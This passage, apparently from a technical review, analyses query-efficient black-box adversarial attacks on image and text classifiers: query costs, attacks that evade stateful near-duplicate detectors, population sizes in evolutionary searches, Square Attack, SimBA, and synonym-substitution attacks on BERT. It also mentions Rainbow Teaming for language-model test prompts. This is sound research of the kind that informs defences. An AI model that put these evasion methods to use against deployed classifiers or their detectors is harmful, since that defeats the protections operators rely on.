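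Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how an attack finds the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary lies halfway along a line divided into 10,000 steps. Repeated halving finds it in 14 queries, about 7 of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the accepted side takes about 5,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to move 100 steps at a time until the first flagged query, then search the last 100 steps one by one.

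| Search | Total queries | Flagged | Cheapest if $c_{flagged}/c_0$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 14 | 7 | below 17 |
| Strides, then steps | 100 | 2 | 17 to 4,900 |
| Single steps | 5,000 | 1 | above 4,900 |

The last column is calculated by putting the counts into the cost formula. Which search is best depends on how much a flagged query costs relative to an unflagged one. In the experiments, the modified RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones, a good trade for most filters. The modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one.

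Later work disputes how both costs are treated. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that the stealthy attacks could make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, so the unflagged queries make up most of the total cost. It argues for minimising that total using the actual ratio between the cost of a flagged query and an unflagged one. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may then limit the sender's rate, block them or have a person investigate. If so, flagged queries should be modelled with a limit on their number rather than a fixed cost for each, because the first few may have no consequence and the next may end the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues' advice to report both counts and let readers apply their own costs works in either case.

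### Raising the price by hiding or blurring the scores

The simplest way for a defender to increase the number of queries an attack needs, without changing the model's decisions, is to return less information. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% within 10,000 queries, while attacks that see full scores nearly always succeed within the same limit.

Hiding only some of the scores protects much less against untargeted attacks. Many services return only the highest few scores. Until an untargeted attack succeeds, the true class has the highest score, so the attacker can still watch that score fall. The attacker loses only the margin, and only if the runner-up's score is missing. In a targeted attack, the chosen class may not appear in the list. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a model that reveals only the top class and its score. The adapted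 attack beat the previous attack of that kind, a version of NES, but mostly did worse than a label-only attack that ignored the score. This is probably because little work had gone into that setting, since extra information can't make the best possible attack worse.

Noise makes the remaining information less reliable. Suppose the defender adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $s$ to the margin in each answer, and two candidates truly differ by $d$. If the attacker averages $k$ queries for each candidate, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. To rank the two correctly about 98% of the time, the attacker needs $d$ to be at least twice that, so

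$$k \ge \frac{8s^2}{d^2}.$$

With $s = 0.02$ and $d = 0.01$, each candidate takes 32 queries instead of one. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries, and so does halving the difference between candidates, which shrinks as a population converges. A search can still work with some wrong rankings, so it may need less averaging than this. The noise reduces the defender's accuracy only slightly, because noise this small changes the label only when the margin is close to zero.

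Zheng and colleagues tested two relatives of this defence in targeted attacks on ImageNet. RND, which adds random noise to each input, mainly raised the number of queries and reduced success only slightly. AAA, which alters the scores to steer the search in the wrong direction, cut success sharply. They contrast both with adversarial training, which teaches the model on adversarial examples. It lowered success rates but left query counts about the same, partly because their averages omit failed attacks. If each failure were counted at the full query budget, adversarial training would also raise the average query count.

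Zheng and colleagues call AAA an ideal lightweight defence, which seems too generous. It works only against attacks that use scores, and an attacker can always ignore the scores and rely on labels. No defence of this type can therefore force an attacker to make more queries than the best label-only attack needs.

### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Stateful detection avoids that ceiling because it looks at the queries themselves. The defender stores what users have submitted and checks whether a new input closely resembles an earlier one. Search attacks are easy to spot in this way. If two candidates $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x$, then

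$$\|x_1 - x_2\|_\infty \le \|x_1 - x\|_\infty + \|x - x_2\|_\infty \le 2\varepsilon.$$

At a limit of 0.05, no pixel value can differ by more than 0.1 between any two candidates. A population of 50 contains 1,225 pairs of candidates in its first generation, and after 100 generations the defender holds 5,000 versions of one photograph. Crossover and selection bring the candidates closer together, since children copy most of their values from their parents. NES samples are the closest. With the usual width of 0.001, two independent samples typically differ by about 0.0014 per value, less than half the gap between neighbouring colour levels in an ordinary image file.

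Detectors differ in what they compare. AdvQDet uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers that changes little under small perturbations. If a new list is too similar to a stored one, the system returns the stored answer, so the attacker learns nothing from the query. AdvQDet usually detects an attack by the third query. QPA links similar queries into a graph and uses the graph's shape to detect attacks. GWAD looks for regular patterns in the differences between consecutive queries rather than in the images themselves.

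OARS, an adaptive attack that had broken earlier detectors, was claimed to have a 0% success rate against GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims and found that they did not hold. GWAD and QPA were vulnerable to attacks under an $L_\infty$ limit, a setting their designers had hardly tested. AdvQDet resisted those attacks, but a new attack designed for such detectors succeeded on 39% of images at a limit of 0.05, 54% at 0.07 and 75.5% at 0.09.

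These figures refute the claim of complete robustness, but the detector still seems to have greatly increased the number of queries an attack needs. The 75.5% is a cumulative rate over 22 runs with different random seeds, and with 700 queries allowed in each run, one image could take as many as 15,400. Square Attack succeeded against an undefended Inception-v3 on 99.7% of images at the stricter limit of 0.05, using 197 queries on average. The comparison is rough because the models and images differ. Ali and colleagues also found that adding random changes to the inputs, such as cropping and resizing, lowered attack success by up to a further 26.5%.

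This protection requires storage and causes false alarms. AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 queries from each of a million users. QPA clears its history every 24 hours, and the QPA paper estimates that an attack would then take 333 days on average, because Square Attack triggers the first alarm after 17.8 queries. At 17.8 queries a day, 333 days amounts to about 5,900 queries, which is many for a score-based attack, so the estimate looks optimistic.

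The harm from false alarms is harder to estimate. Honest users also send near-duplicates, such as consecutive video frames or several shots of the same scene, and a detector that returns a stored answer may give them the wrong one. Ali and colleagues note that the original evaluation of AdvQDet did not measure how often it confuses images of different classes. They recommend that future tests report this rate and include $L_\infty$ limits of several sizes, repeated runs with new random seeds, and at least one attack designed to avoid the detector.

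## How large should the population be, and does it beat a single candidate?

Every candidate costs a query, so a budget of $B$ queries with $\lambda$ new candidates in each generation allows

$$G = \frac{B}{\lambda}$$

generations. With 10,000 queries, a search that tests 500 candidates per generation gets 20 generations, and one that tests six gets about 1,666. A search that tests one candidate at a time can update 10,000 times. The number tested can be smaller than the number kept. GenAttack keeps six candidates, but if it stores the score of the one it carries over unchanged, it needs only five queries per generation and gets nearly 2,000 generations.

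### What a larger generation buys

A simple model illustrates the query overhead of large generations. Suppose the margin is linear near the current image, and a random step of fixed length changes it by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. A single-candidate search takes the step only if it lowers the margin, while a search with a larger generation takes the best of its steps. The table gives the average reduction in the margin in units of $s$.

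| New candidates per generation | Generations in 10,000 queries | Reduction per generation | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.40 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 1,666 | 1.27 | 2,100 |
| 25 | 400 | 1.97 | 790 |
| 500 | 20 | 3.04 | 61 |

Increasing the population from six candidates to 500 uses 83 times as many queries per generation but makes only 2.4 times as much progress, because the best of many random steps improves very slowly as their number grows. An evolution strategy that averages its better candidates loses less efficiency, since it uses more of the query results, but a single candidate still makes the most progress per query in this model.

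The model has no local optima and no noise in the scores, so it leaves out most of the reasons for having a population. It also ignores the time saved by testing candidates in parallel. Lapid and colleagues call parallel testing a major advantage of evolutionary attacks, though it doesn't reduce the number of queries.

A larger first generation also covers more of the search space. If 1% of random perturbations lie in a promising region, six candidates have a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and 500 candidates have a 99% chance. But a search can test 500 starting points and then continue from only the best one, so coverage is a reason to start with many candidates, but not to test 500 in every later generation.

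### From two candidates to hundreds

Published population sizes differ by a factor of about a hundred. GenAttack uses a population of six. Alzantot and colleagues measured the queries and generations needed at several sizes on 20 images, and chose six as a compromise between the two. CMA-ES attacks usually test between 20 and 30 candidates per generation, although EvolBA tests 117. QuEry Attack uses a population of 70, so it can run 142 generations with 10,000 queries. The One Pixel Attack's differential evolution uses 400, which would allow 25 generations with the same number of queries.

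The microbial genetic algorithm keeps a population but updates it after every query. It picks two candidates at random, compares their fitness, copies some of the winner's values into the loser, and then mutates the loser. The code in the University of Auckland's *lecture34 notes* overwrites each of the loser's values with 70% probability. The winner doesn't change, so each contest takes only one new query, to evaluate the changed loser. The best candidate can never lose a contest, so the algorithm preserves it without a separate rule. With a population of five and 10,000 queries, the search uses five queries on the first generation and has 9,995 left for contests.

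*MGAAttack* (2020) applied this algorithm to image classifiers and reported a success rate above 99.90% on ImageNet with 16 queries against VGG19. The attack also draws on transfer from a substitute model, so this result is weaker evidence for tiny populations than it looks. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes a later attack of this type, which makes adversarial examples on a substitute model to which it has full access and uses them as the first population. With such a start, 16 queries allow little evolution, just 11 contests if MGAAttack's population were also five. Suya and colleagues' test of Square Attack showed that such a start can save most of the queries without any population.

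*Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) uses five candidates for a harder task, in which the altered image must fool both a classifier and a tool that shows which parts of the image drove the decision. The paper justifies five by noting that the extra requirement leaves fewer acceptable solutions. This is odd, because scarce solutions are normally a reason to search more widely.

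### One candidate: Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known attack with a single candidate, a random search. Its version for an $L_\infty$ limit works as follows.

1. The algorithm covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it moves each colour up or down by the full limit $\varepsilon$, at random, and queries the model once.
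2. It picks a square at a random position. For each of the three colours it chooses a direction at random and sets every pixel in the square to the limit in that direction.
3. It queries the model with the new image. If the margin is lower than before, it keeps the change, and otherwise it discards it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Each of the first squares covers 5% of the image, or 50 pixels on a side in a 224 × 224 image. The area halves after 10 queries, again after 50 and again after 200, when the side is 18 pixels. By query 8,000 the area has halved eight times and the side is 3 pixels.

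The table compares Square Attack with two of Meunier and colleagues' evolution strategies at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries used by successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.7%, 197, 24 | 100%, 73, 11 | 100%, 31, 1 |
| CMA-ES, full | 99.2%, 630, 259 | 100%, 270, 143 | 99.9%, 219, 107 |
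| CMA-ES, diagonal, corners only | 97.7%, 424, 20 | 98.8%, 417, 20 | 99.5%, 211, 2 |

Square Attack has the lowest mean on all three networks, although the CMA-ES figures come from Meunier and colleagues' paper, which used different images. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with up to 100,000 queries, Square Attack and the full CMA-ES both succeeded on every image, with medians of 2,859 and 4,692 queries respectively. For these attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with a loss that depends on the scores of all classes. They suspect that the margin worked badly because the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so successive changes to the image cancel out. Under an $L_2$ limit, the targeted attack was weaker, failing on 33.5% of images compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack.

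The attacks make very different moves as well as using different numbers of candidates, so their results don't by themselves show that one candidate beats a population. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept a single candidate and varied the moves and the starting pattern in attacks on ResNet-50. Every version succeeded on all 1,000 images.

| Pixels changed at each step | Direction | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
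|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for every value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for every value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The mean ranges from 401 to 73, a factor of 5.5, with no change in population size. The full CMA-ES, at 270, falls in the middle of that range, so the choice of moves can account for the whole difference between the two attacks. An efficient attack at this limit doesn't require a population.

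### One parent with several children

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) describes an attack between these extremes. It keeps one parent, starting with the original image. In each generation it picks a pixel at random and makes $G$ children, each with a different random colour at that pixel. The child with the lowest probability for the true class becomes the next parent, even if it is worse than the old one. Each generation therefore alters about one more pixel, and the search stops when a child fools the model.

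Ilie and colleagues tried three values of the generation size $G$ on 200 MNIST digits with everything else fixed, one of the few tests to isolate its effect. All three versions succeeded on every image.

| Children per generation | Mean queries | Mean pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 301 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 549 | 26.9 |
| 40 | 894 | 21.9 |

With four times as many children per generation, the attack used three times as many queries and changed 25% fewer pixels. Each generation found a better colour for its pixel, so the attack needed fewer generations, but not few enough to offset the extra queries in each one. The best size depends on whether queries or changed pixels matter more. The smallest size tested was ten children, so the test can't show whether a single child would have needed even fewer queries.

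Ilie and colleagues also compared EvoBA with SimBA, a simple attack that tries one small change at a time. On MNIST, EvoBA with ten children succeeded on every image and SimBA on 56%. SimBA's successes took 197 queries on average, and the easiest 56% of EvoBA's took 193. On CIFAR-10, both attacks always succeeded, with EvoBA averaging 179 queries over 2,000 images and SimBA 207 over only 50. On ImageNet, EvoBA took 1,242 queries on 50 images, while the best SimBA figure, from SimBA's own paper, is 1,283 at a success rate of 97.8%.

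These differences are small, and the attacks solve different problems. EvoBA can give a pixel any colour but is designed to change few pixels. SimBA makes small changes and limits their $L_2$ size, and its perturbations on ImageNet were about half as large in $L_2$ norm as EvoBA's. The comparison therefore supports EvoBA as a simple baseline for $L_0$ attacks but provides little evidence on whether several children are better than one.

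### When might a population do better?

The standard argument for a population is that a single candidate can get stuck in local optima, which Zarzecki and Arabas inferred from their one-candidate runs. But whether a point is a local optimum depends on the moves available. Square Attack's first squares each change about 7,500 values at once, so the search can leave a point that no small step improves. When Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated their ResNet-50 test with ten random seeds, the failure rate was 0.0% every time. The landscape may have many local optima, but they rarely stopped this search at a perturbation limit of 0.05.

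Noisy scores do more harm to a search that keeps a single candidate. Suppose each reading of the margin has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the search tests 100 candidates that are really no better than the current one, the luckiest will appear to be about 0.05 better. The search accepts it, stores the false score and then rejects any real improvement smaller than 0.05. It can avoid this by querying the current candidate again before each comparison, but that doubles the number of queries. CMA-ES discards old scores and averages several of its best candidates, so one lucky reading does less harm.

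There is little evidence on how much this matters in attacks. GenAttack uses a population but still had to average repeated queries against one randomised defence. Square Attack, which uses a single candidate, broke another randomised defence that averages the model's answers over random points around the input. It reduced the defended model's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.4%, whereas a gradient-based white-box attack had left it at 76.1%. The defence's averaging probably removed most of the noise, so this was not a hard test.

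The most direct evidence for populations comes from targeted attacks with small perturbation limits. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compares an evolution strategy with one parent and one child, NES with one sample per step, and CMA-ES with 25 candidates over 400 generations, giving each method 10,000 queries. All three searched a 32 × 32 × 3 grid and enlarged it to the image's size. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 and mean queries, counting each failure as 10,000.

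| Setting | One parent, one child | NES, one sample | CMA-ES, 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, limit 0.01 | 22.1%, 8,010 | 35.7%, 6,936 | 83.5%, 3,219 |
| Untargeted, limit 0.03 | 48.6%, 5,245 | 71.0%, 3,523 | 99.6%, 701 |
| Untargeted, limit 0.05 | 70.7%, 2,994 | 89.8%, 1,496 | 99.9%, 294 |
| Untargeted, limit 0.09 | 95.3%, 495 | 98.9%, 250 | 100%, 60 |
| Targeted | 6.2%, 9,640 | 4.2%, 9,702 | 77.1%, 5,485 |

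At a limit of 0.09, the choice of method hardly matters, because random noise fools the network on most images within two queries. At 0.01, CMA-ES succeeds nearly four times as often as the one-child strategy, and twelve times as often in targeted attacks. The one-child strategy tends to succeed early or not at all. At a limit of 0.05, its successful runs took 89 queries on average, while 29% of its runs used all 10,000 queries without succeeding.

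Qiu and colleagues suggest that the population may explain CMA-ES's lead, but say this needs more investigation. That caution is justified because CMA-ES differs from the other methods in other ways. It learns a full covariance matrix for 3,072 values, while neither of the others learns which values should change together. NES with one sample per step is a weak baseline, since it lacks the usual pairs of opposite samples. Its listed step size of 1 also seems far too large for a perturbation limit of 0.05. If that is the width of the sampling distribution, clipping moves about 96% of the values in an early candidate to one end of the allowed range or the other, which makes the samples close to random noise.

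Square Attack's results also suggest that the one-child strategy fails more because of its moves and step sizes than because it has only one candidate. Square Attack also uses one candidate, yet at a limit of 0.05 on the same type of network it succeeded on every image, while the one-child strategy failed on 29%. At 4/255, or about 0.016, it still succeeded on 99.7% of images with a mean of 652 queries, close to what Qiu and colleagues' CMA-ES achieved at 0.03. The images differ, so the comparison is rough.

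### The same question for text

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) removed several of these differences for attacks that replace words with synonyms to fool a text classifier. They gave every search algorithm the same substitutes and the same limits on changes of meaning and grammar. Earlier papers often introduced a new algorithm together with a new list of allowed substitutes, so a higher success rate could come from looser rules. If each of $W$ words has $T$ possible substitutes, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts, or about 3.7 quadrillion for 20 words with five substitutes each.

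Greedy search tries every allowed substitution, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best $b$ texts at each step, so greedy search is a beam of width one. A greedy method that needs fewer queries first ranks the words by importance, for instance by blanking out each one and measuring how far the score falls, and then replaces them in that order. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm each had 60 candidates and at most 20 generations. The table gives results for BERT, a language model trained here to classify reviews, with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Most of the Yelp reviews are much longer than the film reviews. The mean query counts include only successful attacks.

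| Search | Yelp reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by blanking | 55.3%, 232 | 55.6%, 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2%, 1,480 | 59.4%, 69 |
| Beam, width 4 | 65.9%, 5,033 | 64.6%, 170 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 65.8%, 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1%, 8,257 | 65.6%, 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9%, 28,971 | 65.4%, 2,078 |

The beam results are the most useful here because they vary only the number of texts kept. Widening the beam from one text to eight raised success by 4.1 percentage points on Yelp but took 6.5 times as many queries. On film reviews, it raised success by 6.4 points and took 4.4 times as many.

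The genetic algorithm did worse than the beam of width eight. It used more queries in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. Each generation takes more than one query per member of the population of 60, because each mutation tries all the substitutes for one word. With five substitutes, one generation takes about 300 queries.

The swarm had the highest success rate on Yelp, 7.6 points above the widest beam, and used three times as many queries. This fits the idea that populations help most in large, difficult search spaces. But those runs had no common query limit, and a beam of 24 might have done as well with the same number of queries. Yoo and colleagues also plotted success rate against query budget, up to 20,000 queries for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, methods that begin by ranking words led at small budgets, ordinary greedy and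 beam search overtook them at larger ones, and the genetic algorithm and the swarm lagged behind. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long texts or limited time, and beam search or a swarm otherwise.

### Comparisons at equal budgets since 2025

Newer studies have made budgets more equal but haven't settled how large the population should be. Zarzecki and Arabas gave all seven of their optimisers a population of 500, so their results can be used to compare the optimisers but not to judge whether 500 is a good size. With a tenth of the population, each method could have run ten times as many iterations on the same number of queries.

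Duwe and colleagues also used equal budgets, and DACES clearly beat the attack with one parent and one child on ImageNet. But the two attacks differ in where they start, how they adapt their steps and how many candidates they query, so the result can't be credited to the population.

Tests that change only the number of candidates are small or narrow. EvolBA's test used only 10 images and GenAttack's used 20. EvoBA's test of 10, 20 and 40 children and Yoo and colleagues' test of beam widths used more inputs, and both found a modest benefit that required several times as many queries.

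### Keeping variety

A population that has become nearly identical uses as many queries per generation as a varied one but explores hardly more than a single candidate. Mutation is the simplest of several methods attack designers use to prevent or delay this premature convergence. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) describes it as crucial for keeping MGAAttack's population varied and for escaping local optima. The microbial contest also delays convergence, because it changes only one candidate at a time and so spreads good values slowly. With five candidates, though, a few contests are enough for one perturbation to dominate.

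Restarts provide variety without a population. If one run succeeds on an image with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, at least one of $k$ runs succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Five runs of 2,000 queries with a 30% chance each succeed 83% of the time, while one run of 10,000 queries that stalls after the first 2,000 succeeds only 30% of the time. Restarts might have helped the one-child strategy in Qiu and colleagues' experiment because its successes came early. Stopping each run after 500 queries would have allowed 20 attempts. If a fresh attempt had only a 10% chance on the images where the first one failed, 20 such attempts would succeed on 88% of them. Restarts would achieve much less if those images are hard for every attempt.

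Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each against two MNIST classifiers that had been trained on adversarial examples. They counted the attack on an image as successful if any run fooled the classifier. One classifier's accuracy fell to 92.58%, below the 93.33% that the best white-box attack had reached. The other's fell to 88.25%, slightly above the white-box record of 88.13%. The restarts could take up to a million queries per image, which is practical for an evaluator running the model on their own hardware but for few outside attackers.

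Fifty restarts are in effect a population of 50 whose members never exchange anything. They are a useful baseline for an evolutionary attack because any advantage over them at the same total query budget must come from selection and recombination.

Niching keeps different kinds of solution in one population by limiting which candidates compete. In crowding, a form of niching, a child can replace only the existing candidate it most resembles. If one perturbation relies on changes to the sky in a photograph and another on changes to the horse, improving the first doesn't displace the second. However, the search keeps spending queries on weaker niches, and it needs a measure of resemblance that reflects how the perturbations work.

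Quality-diversity methods define the niches explicitly. Dong and colleagues describe them as keeping strong candidates in each of many behavioural categories, usually in an archive. A new candidate enters a category if the category is empty or if it beats the current holder. Rainbow Teaming applies this idea to prompts that test language models, with categories for the kind of harm and the style of the prompt. Candidates from one category can be used to generate candidates for another. Noise is a problem here too, because a candidate with one lucky score can keep its place over better ones. Dong and colleagues point to versions designed for uncertain scores.

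An archive suits an evaluator who wants to find many different failures. It uses the query budget poorly if the aim is one adversarial example for one image, because 10,000 queries spread over 100 categories give each category about 100 on average.

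## When must changes in different parts of an input be coordinated?

A search that improves one part of an input at a time has far fewer possibilities to test than a search for good combinations. Suppose an image has 100 regions, and the attacker can either change each region in a fixed way or leave it alone. There are 100 single changes but $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Testing single changes is enough if one of them lowers the margin at every step, but it fails when two or more regions have to change together to lower it.

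### Separable and interacting regions

A problem is separable if optimising each variable, or each group of variables, on its own produces the best overall solution. The interaction between two regions is the amount by which the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let $m_0$ be the margin of the original image, $m_1$ and $m_2$ the margins with only the first or second region changed, and $m_{12}$ the margin with both changed. The interaction is

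$$I = m_{12} - m_1 - m_2 + m_0.$$

The table gives invented margins for two cases.

| Regions changed | Additive case | Interacting case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First only | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Both | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Interaction | 0 | −1.4 |

In the additive case, the first change lowers the margin by 0.6 and the second by 0.5, whether or not the other is present. A region-by-region search keeps both changes and succeeds. In the interacting case, each change on its own raises the margin by 0.1. A search that accepts a change only if it lowers the margin by itself rejects both, so the margin stays at 1.0, although the two together would fool the model.

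If two regions have to change together, a population can find the pair of changes by chance, since a quarter of random candidates change both. But if ten have to change together, only one random candidate in 1,024 changes them all.

A region-by-region search can succeed even when changes interact. If the four margins were 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and −0.1, the interaction would be −0.5, but each change would help on its own and the search would succeed. The search gets stuck only if a change that is useful in combination looks harmful or useless when tested alone.

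### Testing pairs of regions

Differential grouping, a technique for optimising problems with hundreds or thousands of variables, tests for interaction directly. Komarnicki, Przewozniczek and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Recursive Ranking Grouping for Large Scale Global Optimization*, describe how it measures the effect of changing one variable, changes a second variable, and measures the first effect again. In terms of margins, it marks two regions as interacting if

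$$\left|(m_1 - m_0) - (m_{12} - m_2)\right| > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small threshold that allows for rounding errors. In the interacting case above, the first change raises the margin by 0.1 alone and lowers it by 1.3 when the second is present, a difference of 1.4. In the additive case it lowers the margin by 0.6 both times.

With 100 regions there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, so testing every pair at four queries each takes 19,800 queries. Many of these are repeats, and without them the attacker needs 5,051 queries, with one for the original image, 100 for the single changes and 4,950 for the pairs. An efficient untargeted attack such as Square Attack usually needs far fewer for the whole attack.

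Testing whole groups of variables at once takes fewer tests than checking each pair. As *A Surrogate-Assisted Variable Grouping Algorithm for General Large Scale Global Optimization Problems* (2021) explains, if two groups are separable, every variable in one is separable from every variable in the other, so a single test can rule out interactions between many pairs. Recursive differential grouping halves a group whenever it detects an interaction, and the number of tests grows roughly as $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$. However, opposite interactions can cancel. If one region has an interaction of 0.3 with a second region and −0.3 with a third, testing it against the other two together may detect no interaction.

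The accuracy of differential grouping also depends heavily on the threshold, as Chen, Zhang and Liang (2018) found in *A Global Information Based Adaptive Threshold for Grouping Large Scale Optimization Problems*. Noise in the model's scores is a larger problem. Each test combines four scores, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each score gives the measured interaction a standard deviation of 0.04. To detect an interaction of 0.01 at two standard deviations, the attacker would have to repeat every query 64 times, raising the total from 5,051 queries to 323,264.

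Even an accurate pairwise test can miss important interactions and report irrelevant ones. If three regions work only when all three change, every pair looks independent, and testing every triple among 100 regions would mean testing 161,700 combinations. Komarnicki and colleagues give an example of an irrelevant interaction, minimising $(|x_1| + |x_2|)^2$. Moving $x_1$ from 1 to 2 adds 5 when $x_2$ is 1 and 7 when $x_2$ is 2, so differential grouping reports an interaction, even though the best value of each variable is zero whatever the other is. Monotonicity checking instead tests whether the better of two settings for one variable becomes the worse one when another variable changes. This is closer to what an attacker needs to know, though Komarnicki and colleagues say that earlier versions missed many real interactions.

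### Attacks that change one part at a time

Several successful attacks do no such tests. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which draws directions at random from a fixed set, without repeats. For each direction, it adds a small step to the image and keeps the step if the true class's probability falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, then moves on if that fails too. A direction is either one colour value of one pixel or a broad wave across the image.

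On ResNet-50, the pixel version of SimBA succeeded in 98.6% of untargeted attacks, with a mean of 1,665 queries and an average $L_2$ size of 3.98, while the bandit attack succeeded in 80.5% with 5,251 queries. In targeted attacks, the pixel version succeeded on every image with a mean of 7,899 queries, while NES succeeded on 98.7% with 20,614. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes SimBA as a strong baseline.

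SimBA works because useful single changes are common. In a test on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a step lowered the true class's probability for 73% of single colour values and 98% of cosine waves. The average fall was almost proportional to the step size. The directions could still interact, because a function such as $x_1x_2$ changes in proportion to each variable when the other is fixed, even though it consists entirely of interaction. SimBA also doesn't tightly limit the perturbation's size, and 10,000 accepted steps of 0.2 could produce an $L_2$ size of 20. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether single changes can find the smallest perturbations.

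*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) sets every value of the perturbation to a fixed $L_\infty$ limit, either up or down, so the search only has to choose signs. On ImageNet it starts with 192 blocks, 64 for each colour, all set to "down". It switches blocks to "up" where this raises the loss, switches some back where that raises it further, then splits each block into four and repeats.

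The method relies on approximate submodularity, or diminishing returns: switching a block gains less when more blocks have already been switched. Under exact diminishing returns, a block's current gain can't exceed its last measured gain. The algorithm can therefore remeasure the most promising block and, if its gain is still higher than the last measured gains of all the others, switch it without querying them again. The interacting case in the first table violates diminishing returns, because the second change is harmful alone but very useful after the first.

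Moon and colleagues show that the rule does not hold exactly. In their counterexample, switching one of two values up raises the loss by 0.57 if the other is still down and by 1.43 if it is already up. But the classifier in this example adds the two values, so the interaction comes entirely from the logarithm in the loss and doesn't affect which sign is better. The margin can also create interaction where the class scores have none. Suppose "horse" scores 3 and "deer" and "dog" both score 2, and one change adds 0.8 to "deer" while another adds 0.8 to "dog". Either change alone lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.2, and making both also gives a margin of 0.2.

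The table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with up to 10,000 queries. The last column is for projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps.

| $L_\infty$ limit | Block search, success | Block search, mean queries | PGD, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.3% | 2,141 | 99.5% |
| 0.03 | 95.9% | 1,129 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 722 | 99.9% |

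The block search succeeded on 99.9% of images in targeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on 48.0%, slightly more than PGD's 47.2%.

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the region to a single pixel. For each pixel, the attack tries all eight ways of moving the three colours up or down by the full limit and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin. A surrogate model's gradient sets the order of the pixels. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 224 × 224 images and a limit of 4/255.

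| Query budget | Success |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.0% |
| 50,000 | 89.2% |
| 100,000 | 98.1% |
| 200,000 | 99.6% |
| 400,000 | 99.9% |

One pass over all 50,176 pixels takes 401,408 queries, so the attack fooled the network on 99.9% of images without revising its choice for any pixel. On CIFAR-10, where one pass takes 8,192 queries, it succeeded on 99.6% of images within 10,000 queries.

A ranking based on each pixel's separate effect also remained useful after thousands of other pixels had changed. With 20,000 queries, a random pixel order gave 54.9% success on ImageNet, while ranking pixels by the target network's own gradient at the original image gave 86.1%.

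Wang, Chang and colleagues claim that after one pass no change to a single pixel can improve the result. This is true only if the pixels don't interact, because a later change can make an earlier pixel worth changing again. The search has reached a coordinate-wise optimum, where no single-pixel change helps, only when a whole pass brings no improvement. An attack that stops at such a point can still fail completely, as in the interacting case above, where the original image is already a coordinate-wise optimum.

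Wang, Chang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but they did not test it against Square Attack, which needed far fewer queries on the same type of network at the same limit. Changing one pixel at a time may be sufficient, but it is slow on large images.

### Interactions inside perturbations

There is also direct evidence that parts of a perturbation interact. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, measured interactions in perturbations produced by white-box attacks. They define the interaction between two units of a perturbation as the four-margin difference given earlier, averaged over subsets of the other units. They use the negative of the margin, so a positive value means the units help each other.

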